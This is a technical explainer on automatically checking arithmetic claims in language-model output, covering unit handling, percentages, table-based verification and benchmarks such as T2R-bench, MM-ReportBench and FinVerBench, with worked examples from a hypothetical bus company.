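A units library stores each number with its unit. It defines every unit in terms of a few base units, so a kilometre is 1,000 metres and a minute is 60 seconds. The dimension of a quantity is the combination of base quantities behind its unit, so any speed has the dimension length divided by time. When a program multiplies or divides two quantities, the library multiplies or divides their units too. It allows addition and subtraction only if the dimensions match.

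In Pint, a widely used units library for Python, the check looks like this:

```python
from pint import UnitRegistry

ureg = UnitRegistry()
distance = ureg.Quantity(90, "km")
time = ureg.Quantity(45, "minutes")

(distance / time).to("km/hour")    # 120 km/h
distance + time                    # raises DimensionalityError
```

The quotient is 2 km per minute, which Pint converts to 120 km/h. This conversion exposes the error. A program that only compared dimensions would still accept 2 km/h, because kilometres per minute and kilometres per hour are both speeds. Pint calculates with floats by default, so the checker should test whether the result falls within the interval for the printed number (here 1.5 to 2.5).

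Developers can also define their own units, such as passengers or dogs. In the dog-food problem, this would show that the calculation leaves out the number of dogs. If the first operand is 5 kilograms per dog per day, multiplying it by 7 days gives 35 kilograms per dog, which doesn't match a total in kilograms. This works only if the extraction step keeps the words "per dog".

The same name can refer to different units. The Python library Pint treats "pounds" as a unit of mass, so a checker has to map the £ sign to a currency unit that the developer defines. Pint's "gallon" is the American one, about 3.79 litres, while a British gallon is about 4.55. If a checker used the default to convert a British bus company's fuel from gallons to litres, the result would be about a sixth too low.

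### Errors with matching units

Dimensional analysis tests whether the units in a calculation are consistent, so it can't find a wrong factor that has no unit. If a bus route is 12 km long in each direction and a model gives the distance for five round trips as 5 × 12 = 60 km, the unit is correct, but the distance should be 120 km.

Different quantities can also have the same dimension. Torque, the turning effect of a force, is measured in newton metres, and a newton metre of energy is a joule. Pint therefore converts a torque of 6.79 newton metres to 6.79 joules without an error. Gross and net amounts share a unit too. If the bus company refunds £400,000 of its £4.48 million fare income, the income per passenger is £1.40 before refunds and about £1.28 after them. To catch a mix-up, the checker has to store and compare the name of each quantity as well as its unit.

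A percentage calculated from the wrong base also passes, since a percentage has no dimension whatever the base.

### Percentages

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) contains a sample question about a margin that rises from 12% to 15%, and lists confusing percentage points with relative change as a possible mistake. The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points, while a relative change is a percentage of the starting value.

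| Claim about a rise from 12% to 15% | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up 3 percentage points | 15 − 12 | pass |
| Up 25% | 3 / 12 | pass |
| Up 3% | 12 × 1.03 = 12.36 | fail |
| Up 20% | 3 / 15, the wrong base | fail |

People often write "up 3%" when they mean 3 percentage points. The checker should still fail the claim, but it can report that "3 percentage points" would be correct, which makes the mistake easy to fix.

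Percentages with different bases can't simply be added or averaged. In the bus company example, fares rise by 10% and passenger numbers fall by 5%, so income rises by 4.5%, not 5%, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. Likewise, if 90% of 60 buses at one depot and 50% of 24 at another run on time, the overall figure is 66 out of 84, or 79%, while the plain average of the two percentages is 70%.

A percentage change also needs the right sign. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested language models on financial calculations. Mistral-7B, an older small model, got none of the quarterly or yearly percentage changes right, and reported a decline from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion (−9.44%) as a rise of 6.83%. The newer Ministral 3 8B solved 72% of all the problems, but every change it got wrong was missing its minus sign, as in 11.30 for −11.30. A grader that ignores signs, as EngTrace's final-answer rule does, would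 accept these answers.

In prose, "fell by 11.3%" is correct without a minus sign, so the checker should combine the number with the verb before comparing values. If the starting value is negative, the percentage-change formula gives a misleading result: a company that goes from a loss of £2 million to a profit of £1 million has a change of −150%. The checker should treat a percentage based on a loss as not checkable.

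Another common error is to multiply by 100 twice or not at all. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) lists percentage-change questions on which a model's results had the wrong scale. The expected label was "percent", but the model usually gave no label, and in a few cases it gave "thousand" or "million". A checker can avoid the problem by storing 6.7% as the fraction 67/1000 and using the percent sign only when it prints the value. Unlike `math_equal`, it then doesn't need to accept answers that are 100 times too large.

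### Thousands, millions and conversions done twice

Financial documents often state the scale once, in a heading such as "in millions", and leave it out of the figures. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) gives an example in which a model copied a revenue figure but missed this label, answering $4,480 instead of $4.48 billion. The paper describes the answer as 1,000 times too small, but read literally, it is a million times too small.

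Some calculations can't reveal a scale error because the scale cancels. Growth from 3.0 to 3.2 is 6.7% whether the figures are in thousands or millions. *TrustDABench* (2026) tests models by changing the units in a table and its headings but not the question, and it excludes such cases for this reason. So a pass on the 6.7% is no evidence that the passenger numbers have the right scale. A pass on a total or product, such as the fare income, is better evidence.

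Errors also occur when it is unclear which part of a system should convert a value. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs and code converts them to a common form. One graph showed the square of the quantity needed. Sometimes both the model and the code took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake made the result wrong by about eight orders of magnitude, even when the model had read the graph correctly.

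The developers then had the model name the quantity and return the plotted values unchanged, so that only the code did any conversion. The error for that graph fell to 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%. Because the model might still convert a value without being asked, the code also checks whether the size of the values is plausible for the named quantity. An arithmetic checker can work the same way, with the extracting model copying the number and unit as printed and the code doing every conversion.

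### Temperatures and money

Most conversions only multiply by a factor, but temperature scales also have different zero points. A temperature of 10 °C is 50 °F, while a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F. Pint has separate units for a temperature (`degC`) and a difference (`delta_degC`), and the checker has to choose between them from words like "rose by" or "warmer than". Temperature ratios are physically meaningful only on a scale that starts at absolute zero, such as kelvin. On that scale, 20 °C is 1.035 times 10 °C, not twice as hot.

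Currencies have no fixed conversion factor. Suppose a bus company's income grows from £4.20 million to £4.48 million while the pound falls from $1.40 to $1.25. Its income rises by 6.7% in pounds but falls by 4.8% in dollars, from $5.88 million to $5.60 million. A checker can't verify a converted amount without the date and source of each exchange rate.

Prices from different years raise a similar difficulty, because a change can be measured with or without adjusting for inflation. If a fare went from £1.00 to £1.40 while prices in general rose by 35%, the increase is 40% in cash terms but only 3.7% after inflation. Both figures are correct. If the text doesn't mention inflation, the cash figure is the natural reading, and the checker should record that assumption.

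### When a unit is missing or different

A model may leave out the unit or use a different one from the reference answer. The checker can then convert the value, infer the unit from the question, reject the answer, or return "not checkable". The table shows one sensible policy for a question that asks for a torque in newton metres (N·m) and has a reference answer of 6.79 N·m.

| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
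|---|---|---|
| 679 N·cm | pass | Equal after conversion |
| 6.79 | pass | The question fixes the unit |
| 6.79 kN·m | fail | 1,000 times too large |
| 6.79 J | fail | A joule is a unit of energy |
| 6.79, if neither the question nor the answer names a unit | not checkable | Several units are possible |

The torque question comes from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), a system that compares a model's answer with a reference. One model studied recurring errors in a set of 5,000 examples and proposed rules in code. The system kept a rule only if it caused no new errors when run on the same examples. The rule for missing units accepts the bare number 6.79 because the question asks for newton metres. If the answer contains several final numbers or a unit the rule doesn't cover, the rule abstains and a language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, decides.

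AutoVerifier reached an average accuracy of 93.05% on four benchmarks. When Zhao and colleagues sent the cases decided by the numeric and unit rules back to the language model, accuracy fell by 0.26 percentage points. These rules had decided 369 cases and corrected 22 of the model's errors. They also cover tolerances and scientific notation, so the missing-unit rule alone probably had a smaller effect, though its size is unknown.

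Feng, An and colleagues (2025) were more lenient about units in *CoSineVerifier*. Their verifier is a small language model that can call a Python interpreter and a unit-conversion tool. They prompt it to count 16 as a match for 16 km and to accept any answer that is "numerically correct but without units". If the question asks for metres and the reference is 16 km, a bare 16 would pass under this rule, even though it is 1,000 times too small. The verifier scored between 89.7% and 96.6% on three benchmarks, but these scores don't isolate the effect of the unit rule.

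A correct conversion tool isn't enough if the verifier gives it the wrong input. In one example, the verifier had to compare −7.00 kJ/mol with a reference of 5.48 × 10^22 eV per mole, but passed 7.0 to the tool without the minus sign. The tool returned 4.37 × 10^22, and the verifier correctly rejected the answer. Had the answer been −8.78 kJ/mol, the same mistake would have made it appear to match the reference.

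According to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), models acting as judges were inconsistent when the reference was 3.5 m/s and the answer was 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. Answers could also differ because one calculation used 9.8 m/s² for gravity and another used 9.81. The judges' verdicts served as rewards in training, so correct reasoning was sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalized. Reflection rewrote the questions to specify the unit, the precision and any constants. This removes the ambiguity from the questions themselves, though the report gives no figures for how much the change helped.

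A developer who controls the prompt can also ask the model to state its units. Even then, models often omit them or fail to check them. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on university-level science problems with explicit requirements, such as stating the units and showing that they are consistent. GPT-5.1 had the highest pass rate on the unit requirement, at 45.8%, and GPT-4o never passed it. A model could give the right unit and still fail for leaving out the consistency check, so these rates don't show how often the units were wrong.

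How a checker should treat a missing unit depends on what the answer is for. In training, it may be better to accept a bare number than to penalise good reasoning over a missing label. In text that people will read, a missing unit can mislead them even if the number is right, so the checker should pass the arithmetic only when the context determines the unit, and should report the omission.

### VerityMath's unit checks

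An early attempt to have models check their own units came from Toh, Puduppully and Chen (2023), in *VerityMath*. They trained small models to solve GSM8K problems by writing programs in which every quantity had a unit and an `assert` statement tested the units after each equation. An `assert` stops the program if its condition is false. A speed calculation in this style would be:

```python
speed = distance / time
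speed_unit = Counter({"km": 1, "hours": -1})
assert speed_unit == distance_unit - time_unit
```

The numbers in `Counter` are exponents, so −1 for hours means "per hour". Dividing quantities subtracts their exponents, but Python's standard `Counter` drops negative results when subtracting, so the researchers had to write a different version.

Unlike Pint, this method relies on the model to label everything correctly and to supply the conversion factors. If the model sets `time` to 45 and labels it as hours, the assertion passes and the speed is again 2 km/h. A conversion factor of 100 minutes per hour would also pass, because its unit is correct.

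The table compares these models with versions trained on ordinary programs. It shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems each model solved, first overall and then for problems involving several units.

| Model | Ordinary programs, all | With unit checks, all | Ordinary programs, several units | With unit checks, several units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 55.4 | 46.2 | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| Code Llama | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
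| Mistral | 70.4 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 63.7 |

The unit checks lowered every score, most of all on the problems they were meant to help with. The training set with unit checks was smaller (4,480 examples against 6,877). But Mistral also did worse with unit checks when both versions had 1,000 examples (56.0% against 63.8%), so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

Wrong assertions were part of the problem, stopping a correct Mistral program on 2.3% of the single-unit problems and 8.0% of those with several units. In one case, the model used the correct number of seconds in an hour, 3,600, but gave it a unit that included kilobits. Without the assertions, the same programs would have solved about 73% of the test set, more than the version trained on ordinary programs did.

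Under this scoring, assertions could lower the score but not raise it, because a problem still counted as unsolved when an assertion stopped a wrong program. The results of Toh and colleagues therefore show that small models from 2023 often wrote faulty unit checks, but not how many real errors those checks caught. A checker can make better use of a failed assertion by sending the claim for review.

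### Newer tests of unit errors

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested whether models still get a problem right when its quantities are given in smaller units but the question asks for the answer in the original unit. Four of the five systems, all with openly available weights, solved between 97.1% and 99.9% of these problems. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, solved 69.9%, compared with 98.0% of the same problems in their original units.

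In 265 of Mistral's 301 errors, the answer was off by an exact power of ten. One problem was to find the total length, in metres, of 11 boards that were each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then gave the final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. A check of the multiplication would pass, and so would a check that the answer has a number followed by a valid unit of length. To catch the mistake, a check has to convert the product to metres.

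The errors were concentrated in two of the four types of problem, and Mistral ran with its reasoning mode off and usually gave very short answers. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how often current models make unit errors when they reason at length. Atta-Duncan also found that his own parser caused many apparent failures because it couldn't read numbers like "1.494 x 10^4". On problems with scientific notation, the five systems scored between 0.5% and 34.7% before he converted the notation, and between 88.6% and 99.6% afterwards.

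An error in one step can carry over into the rest of an answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted wrong unit conversions in partly finished solutions and had models complete them. Accuracy fell by about 9% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected, but in one example GPT-4o mini used a wrong value in a further conversion. Models often corrected planted arithmetic errors but tended to carry unit errors forward without comment. The size of the effect is uncertain because many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

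Asking a model whether two quantities agree is also risky when they are close. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m. Accuracy fell as the two lengths became more similar. The differences between the printed numbers and between the units predicted the models' choices better than the true lengths did. The study covered short answers without extended reasoning. Code can convert the units exactly, so there is little reason to leave this step to a model.

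Unit errors are more common in some kinds of problems than in others. *CMPhysBench* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify models' mistakes on condensed-matter physics problems, and fewer than 2% were unit errors. Many more came from applying the wrong concept or from faulty mathematics. But a unit error can make a figure wrong by a factor of 1,000, and it is easy to check for.

When a claim fails, the checker can divide the computed value by the stated one and see whether the result is a familiar conversion factor. For the train, the ratio is 60, which suggests a confusion of minutes and hours. For the boards, the stated length is 100 times too large, which suggests a confusion of centimetres and metres. A match may be a coincidence, so the claim should still fail, but the ratio can help a reviewer find the error.

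## Claims calculated from tables and other sources

To check the bus company's 6.7% rise in passengers, a program first has to find the previous year's count in the annual report. The right cell depends on the entity (the whole company or one of its services), the period (a calendar or financial year) and the definition (with or without people travelling on free passes).

An error in reading a table looks like an arithmetic error. If the model divided correctly but read the wrong row, its result differs from the recomputed one, just as it would if it had divided incorrectly. If the checker read the wrong row, a correct claim fails with the same kind of mismatch. The claim record should therefore include the table, row and column of each operand, so that a reviewer can tell these cases apart.

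### From a claim to a query

Suppose a model writes "City passenger numbers were up 6.7%", and the annual report contains this table:

| Year | Service | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | City | 2,400,000 |
| 2025 | Country | 600,000 |
| 2025 | Total | 3,000,000 |
| 2026 | City | 2,520,000 |
| 2026 | Country | 680,000 |
| 2026 | Total | 3,200,000 |

If the checker loads the table into a database under the name `traffic`, it can calculate the growth in SQL, the standard language for database queries:

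```sql
SELECT 100.0 * (SUM(CASE WHEN year = 2026 THEN passengers END)
              - SUM(CASE WHEN year = 2025 THEN passengers END))
             / SUM(CASE WHEN year = 2025 THEN passengers END)
FROM traffic
WHERE service = 'City';
```

The query returns 5.0, so the claim fails. Without the last line, the query still runs but returns 6.67, and the claim passes. Leaving out that line is an easy mistake, and the model probably made the equivalent mistake of using the company's total when it wrote the sentence.

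The shorter query contains two mistakes. It covers every service, not just City, and it adds the total rows to the rows they summarise, which counts each passenger twice. The double counting doesn't change the percentage, because growth from 6.0 to 6.4 million is the same as growth from 3.0 to 3.2 million. If the query also returned its operands, the 6.4 million would stand out, since the whole company carried only 3.2 million. Another test is to change a cell that shouldn't matter, such as the 2026 figure for Country. The growth in City passengers should stay the same, but the shorter query's result changes.

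When a claim fails, the checker can try neighbouring cells to find out what went wrong. Here it would find that 6.7% is the growth for all services and could report this to a reviewer as a possible explanation. The claim should still fail, because a large table offers many chances for a coincidental match. A table of 20 services over ten years contains 180 year-on-year changes. If these fell at random between 0% and 10%, a percentage with one decimal place in that range would match at least one of them about 84% of the time.

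### T2R-bench

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *T2R-bench*, automated this kind of check for whole reports. They gave 25 language models industrial tables and had them write article-length reports in answer to 910 questions about 457 tables. Their check of the numbers has five steps:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and uses patterns to find the ones with numbers.
2. A language model turns each group of these sentences into a question whose answer should be the same numbers.
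3. Three code-writing models (Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, Deepseek-Coder and CodeLlama-70B-Instruct) each write a Python program that reads the source file and answers the question.
4. Another language model groups the three results and keeps one that at least two models share. If no two agree, the question drops out.
5. A language model compares that result with the original sentence and gives a score from 0 to 1.

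The programs in step 3 read the file directly, so they can handle tables that are too large for a prompt. The 38 largest tables average almost 12 million cells. The models that write the reports don't have these programs, and the researchers truncated any table that didn't fit in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest numerical accuracy, at 53.5%, but its accuracy fell from 74.6% on single tables to 28.4% on the extremely large ones. Some of that drop must come from the missing data.

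The method has some avoidable weaknesses. It uses language models for the vote and the final comparison, although code could compare the numbers by a fixed rule. The instructions for the vote treat a result of 0 as no answer, so the check can't confirm a true statement that a depot had no accidents. The questions the models disagree on are also likely to be harder, so the score may describe the easier claims better than the rest.

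Turning a sentence into a question can also lose information. The example sentence in the prompt for step 2 is about a car dealer and gives two sales figures for the Odyssey, 116 and 39. The example question asks for Odyssey sales twice without distinguishing between the two figures.

In one of the published examples, a report is wrong throughout but its figures still add up. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the report from a table of seven stock movements handled by two employees, Wang Jing and Li Kaihua. The percentages in the last column are relative to the correct values.

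| Quantity | In the report | From the table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received by Wang Jing | 91 | 101 | 9.9% |
| Received by Li Kaihua | 369 | 368 | 0.3% |
| Received in total | 460 | 469 | 1.9% |
| Sent out in total | 274 | 279 | 1.8% |
| Left in stock | 186 | 190 | 2.1% |

All five figures are wrong, but 91 + 369 is 460, and 460 − 274 is 186. The report also gives Li Kaihua's average delivery as 92.25, which is 369 / 4. A checker that took its numbers from the report's text would pass all three calculations. The four deliveries in the table add up to 368, so the average should be 92.0.

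The reference material for the same table contains an error that recalculating totals would not catch. Human annotators approved a statement that Li Kaihua's inventory fell from 41 to 16. Both numbers are in the table, but they are stocks of two different products. A check that looks up each number separately would pass the statement. To catch the error, a checker has to test whether the two cells describe the same thing at different times.

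### MM-ReportBench

*MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) adapts this method for reports that include charts. The benchmark has 386 tasks based on 185 tables. A model extracts the sentences with numbers and writes a question for each claim, with the claimed value as the target answer. Three code-writing models then separately write SQL queries and run them on the source tables. A claim counts as verified if at least two of the three agree within 1%.

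Lin and Tang don't specify whether the results have to agree with each other or with the claim. They presumably mean the claim, since agreement between two results doesn't verify a claim unless they are also compared with it. The score is the share of claims that the check verifies, so a claim that none of the queries can answer seems to count against the report. In T2R-bench, such a claim has no effect on the score. Counting uncheckable claims separately would avoid both distortions.

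Six business analysts rated 100 of the reports, and their ratings correlated at 0.94 with the automatic scores for factual grounding, which combine numerical accuracy with coverage of the main findings. This is some evidence that the method is useful for comparing reports, but it doesn't show how often the method misjudges an individual claim. Lin and Tang also read 200 reports and found invented or wrong numbers in 38.5%. These numbers were often ten times too large or too small, or came from the wrong column. A 1% margin is narrow enough to catch most errors of that size if the queries are right.

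### What agreement between models shows

Agreement between queries is good evidence against accidental errors. If each of three queries is wrong for 20% of claims, for unrelated reasons, at least two will be wrong for about 10% of claims, and they will seldom return the same wrong value.

This protection disappears when the errors have a common cause. In both benchmarks, the three models answer the same question, which another model wrote from the claim. Suppose "Passenger numbers were up 6.7%" appears in a paragraph about city services, and the question leaves out the word "city". All three models may then return 6.67. Each has answered the question correctly, so a fourth model wouldn't help. MM-ReportBench is less prone to this problem because its question-writing model receives the whole report and the tables, while the one in T2R-bench receives only the sentences it has to convert.

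It would be safer to have two models write their own questions from the full paragraph, and to require them to agree on which cells to use as well as on the result. They could still agree on a misreading caused by the table itself. If one column is headed "passengers" and another "journeys", most models may choose the same wrong one, and only the definitions in the annual report can show which column is correct.

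### What a 1% margin hides

In the stock report, a 1% margin would reject four of the five wrong totals but accept 369 when the correct total is 368. It would also accept the average of 92.25, although the correct value to two decimal places is 92.00.

The margin is least useful against a common mistake, reading a cell from the wrong year, because many figures change slowly. If a company carried 3.17 million passengers one year and 3.20 million the next, a model that confuses the two years is off by only 0.9%, and the claim passes.

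MM-ReportBench is more lenient when it compares percentages in the text with a chart. It allows a difference of two percentage points, so any figure from 3% to 7% matches a chart value of 5%. The claim that city passenger numbers rose by 6.7% would pass this test, although the true figure is 5.0%. An interval based on the printed digits would reject 6.7%, 369 and 92.25.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

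A developer can restrict which numbers appear as verified, instead of searching for the source of a finished number. Proof-Carrying Numbers, the protocol mentioned earlier, does this by tying each number to a structured record, which contains an identifier, the quantity, the entity, the period, the value and the unit. The model writes the number inside a marker with the record's identifier, and the software that displays the answer compares the number with the record's value.

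A number then has one of three statuses. It is verified if it matches its record, flagged if it doesn't, and bare if the model gave it no marker. Solatorio defines four policies for what counts as a match:

| Policy | A number matches if |
|---|---|
| Exact | it equals the stored value |
| Rounded | both numbers are equal after rounding to a chosen number of decimals |
| Alias | it equals the stored value after a permitted change of scale, such as K for thousand |
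| Tolerance | it is close enough and the text includes a word such as "about" |

The choice of policy can change whether a claim passes. In one of Solatorio's examples, the stored growth of the Philippine economy in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The exact policy flagged this figure although it was correctly rounded. In another, the stored value is 5.7% and the model writes 6%, which passes if the policy allows rounding to a whole number.

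The rounded policy rounds both numbers, as Math-Verify's numerical step does. With rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4% would therefore also match a stored 5.7%. The software should round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the text displays.

The protocol guarantees that every number marked as verified matches the record its marker names, under the chosen policy. A model can't fake a mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display software ignores such text and adds the marks itself. But the software doesn't compare the rest of the sentence with the record. If a model wrote about the Philippines but attached the record for Vietnam, the software would mark the correct Vietnamese figure as verified. A reader could notice the mistake only if the interface displayed the record's country and year.

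The protocol also doesn't cover calculated values. The bus company's 3.2 million passengers could have a mark, but the 6.7% could have one only if the source published the growth rate. Solatorio suggests later extending the protocol to ratios and totals by applying fixed functions to the stored records. The model would then name two passenger counts and a growth function, and no other model would have to write a query, but the first model could still choose the wrong records.

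How many numbers get checked depends on how reliably the model adds the markers. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models added them reasonably often after prompting or light training, but gives no figures.

### SAGE

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them without human help. Before writing, SAGE receives a list of the measured numbers it may put in its tables, with instructions such as to leave out a standard deviation it never measured. A program then compares every number in the draft's tables with a registry of measured values, which also includes rounded versions, percentages and some permitted calculations. If a number isn't within 1% of any entry, the program replaces it with dashes.

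Each number left in the tables is therefore close to some value in the registry, but it may be in the wrong place. The program searches the whole registry for each value, so one experiment's accuracy could pass in another experiment's row. Proof-Carrying Numbers avoids this by naming a specific record.

Coincidental matches also become more likely as the registry grows. If the registry contained 50 values spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, a 1% tolerance would let through about 60% of made-up numbers in that range. This is a realistic concern, since one of SAGE's experiments grew to 216 conditions.

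A measured value can also be wrong. In one forecasting experiment, SAGE's code used the wrong denominator for an error measure. The resulting values were real program output, so a registry would have accepted them. A different part of SAGE flagged them as implausible and triggered a correction to the code.

The check covers only tables, which led to contradictions within the papers. One draft gave a standard deviation of 0.0002 in the text, but the program had blanked the same figure in the table as unverified. Another draft named the Friedman-1 dataset, although the code had used California Housing. Ma and colleagues also found a parsing error that turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000" and had removed 24 correct values from one paper before they fixed it.

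### Incomplete sources and FinVerBench

Even a correct query gives a misleading result if the source leaves out some of the operands. Panda (2026) found this to be a serious problem in company accounts when testing, in *FINVERBENCH*, whether language models can tell if a company's financial statements are consistent.

Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies from filings in XBRL, the labelled format described earlier. It created errors by changing one figure at a time by between 0.5% and 20%. The main comparison used 105 cases, 43 unaltered and 62 with an error. Panda excluded three other cases because the model couldn't see the changed figure.

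Of the fourteen models that completed the test, nine reported errors in 95–100% of the unaltered statements, which makes their warnings almost useless. One model found all 62 errors and made no false rejections, but it found only 79% of the errors when Panda rounded the altered figures to the same precision as the rest of the statement. Before the rounding, a model could notice a figure like $534.66 million among whole millions without adding anything up. Rounding may also have made some of the smallest errors impossible to detect, because the prompt told models to ignore differences of up to one unit in the last reported digit.

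Panda also tested a program that checks fixed accounting rules, first with 15 rules and then with 30.

| Checker | Errors found | Unaltered statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 52.8% | 0% |
| Program with 30 rules | 100% | 100% |
| Best-calibrated model, unrounded figures | 100% | 0% |
| Best-calibrated model, rounded figures | 79.0% | 0% |

The program's arithmetic is exact, so its mistakes come from the choice of rules. With 15 rules, it found every mismatch between two statements but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement, because it had no rule for the rest. The additional rules covered totals whose components were partly missing from the data. For example, the cash a company spends on investing includes acquisitions and equipment purchases, but the extracted data contained only the equipment purchases. A rule that treated these purchases as equal to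 the total found differences of more than 1,000% in correct statements.

The language models may have made the same mistake. Their prompt listed simplified subtotals to check, which could lead a model to assume that the visible items were complete. Panda has written another prompt that warns against this assumption, but leaves a full comparison of prompts to future work. The high rate of false rejections may be due as much to the prompt as to the models.

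The table doesn't support a direct ranking of the program and the model, because Panda tested the program on a larger set of 1,942 errors. Panda also chose the 15 rules because they were certain to hold in the unaltered data. It had already discarded companies with inconsistent data and calculated some missing figures from others, so the program would probably make some false rejections on raw filings.

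The sample for the models is also small. No false rejections in 43 statements is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Finding 79% of 62 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 67% to 87%. Panda is the study's only author and ran each case once per model. Panda presents the results as evidence about how to design such tests, not as a ranking of models.

A checker shouldn't fail a total until it has evidence that the table lists every component. Without that evidence, a mismatch is usually not checkable. The exception is when no component can be negative and the listed ones already exceed the total by more than rounding can explain. In that case at least one figure must be wrong, even if the table leaves some components out.

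## Measuring the checker's errors and using its verdicts

Every checker makes mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on how its verdicts are used. False rejections and false acceptances need to be measured separately, because a change that reduces one often increases the other. For example, a wider tolerance accepts more correct claims but also more wrong ones.

### How to test a checker

A test of the checker should start with a sample of the texts it will handle in use. A person marks every arithmetic claim in them, including any that the extraction step missed, and labels each one right, wrong or impossible to decide from the text and its sources. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the coverage and both error rates. The person should label the claims before seeing the verdicts, since a "fail" could sway their judgment of a doubtful claim. A second person should label part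 of the sample independently, because people will disagree about some claims, such as whether growth by a factor of 1.94 counts as doubling.

If 2% of claims are wrong, such a sample of 500 includes only about ten errors. A checker that catches nine of the ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. The same sample gives a much better estimate of the false rejection rate. If the checker rejects none of the 490 correct claims, that rate is probably below 0.8%.

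Planted errors make up for a shortage of real ones. A program takes claims that people have labelled correct and changes the stated result by a known amount, so the right verdict is known in advance. The changes should range from one unit in the last printed digit to factors of 10 and 1,000. An evaluation should report the catch rate for each size, because an average depends on the mix of sizes. Other planted errors can imitate common mistakes, such as using a cell from the wrong year, dropping a minus sign or taking a percentage of the wrong base. If the changed number appears again later in the text, the program should change it there too, since real mistakes usually carry forward.

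A checker cannot detect some planted errors from the text. For example, if the tester changes 28% to 29% in "from 3.2 to 4.1 million, up 28%", the claim still fits the rounded operands. The tester should count these cases separately.

A third test is to rewrite correct claims without changing their meaning, for example by adding a line break or an extra space, and see whether the checker still passes them, as it should. The rewrites have to keep the printed precision as well as the value, so "£4.50 million" is not a fair rewrite of "£4.5 million".

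### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong claims and rejects 3% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Pass | 2 | 951 | 953 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 47 flagged claims, or 38%, are real errors. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so rejecting even 3% of them produces more false flags than real ones. Cutting that rate to 1% would raise the share of flagged claims that are real errors to 65%, whereas catching every wrong claim would raise it only to 40%. Passes are much more dependable, with only 0.2% of them wrong.

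The share of real errors among the flags also depends on how often the writer of the text makes errors. If 10% of the claims were wrong, 77% of the same checker's flags would be real errors. In a test set where half the claims contain planted errors, the figure would be 97%, which is a poor guide to ordinary use. FacTool's published test has this problem to a lesser degree, because 13% of the claims in the sample were wrong. With GPT-4 writing the code, 38 of FacTool's 43 rejections were right. If only 2% of the claims had been wrong and FacTool's error rates had stayed the same, about half of its rejections would have been right.

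False rejections also add up within a long answer. If they are independent, an answer with ten correct claims has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once.

### Xin's audit of four answer checkers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used rewrites to test programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from the mathematics problem collections GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and Xin generated the other 2,000 to cover rarer forms such as sets and intervals.

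A program applied 43 transformations to these answers. Some preserve the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to label the results. Others change the meaning, for example by moving a number by one, so any acceptance is an error. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four configurations:

- Math-Verify with its default setting, which reads LaTeX
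- Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions
- a text normaliser descended from the DeepSeek-Math project, which tidies both answers and compares them as text
- a cascade that compares the text, then the numbers with a relative tolerance of 10^-4, then the expressions in SymPy

Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, and ran every comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit. The last column of the table, calculated from Xin's published counts, shows how each configuration did on all 31,266 rewrites with the same meaning.

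| Configuration | Accepted, forms it should handle | Returned a verdict | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

The text normaliser leads because of the scoring rule. The normaliser rejected every set and every unreduced fraction, but Xin didn't count those rejections because it was never claimed to handle such answers. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

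Xin counted crashes and timeouts separately from rejections, which shows that the cascade and Math-Verify fail differently. The cascade accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, and all its failures were parsing errors. Math-Verify always returned a verdict, and its errors were wrong rejections. The cascade therefore needs a better parser, while Math-Verify needs to treat more forms as equal. Counting crashes as rejections would also have credited the cascade with rejecting wrong answers that it could not parse.

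Xin found that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain setting. Both settings accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Hugging Face had earlier blamed LaTeX parsing when one grading setup accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. Xin's result suggests that some of the failures in such setups come from whitespace and punctuation, which are much easier to fix than LaTeX parsing.

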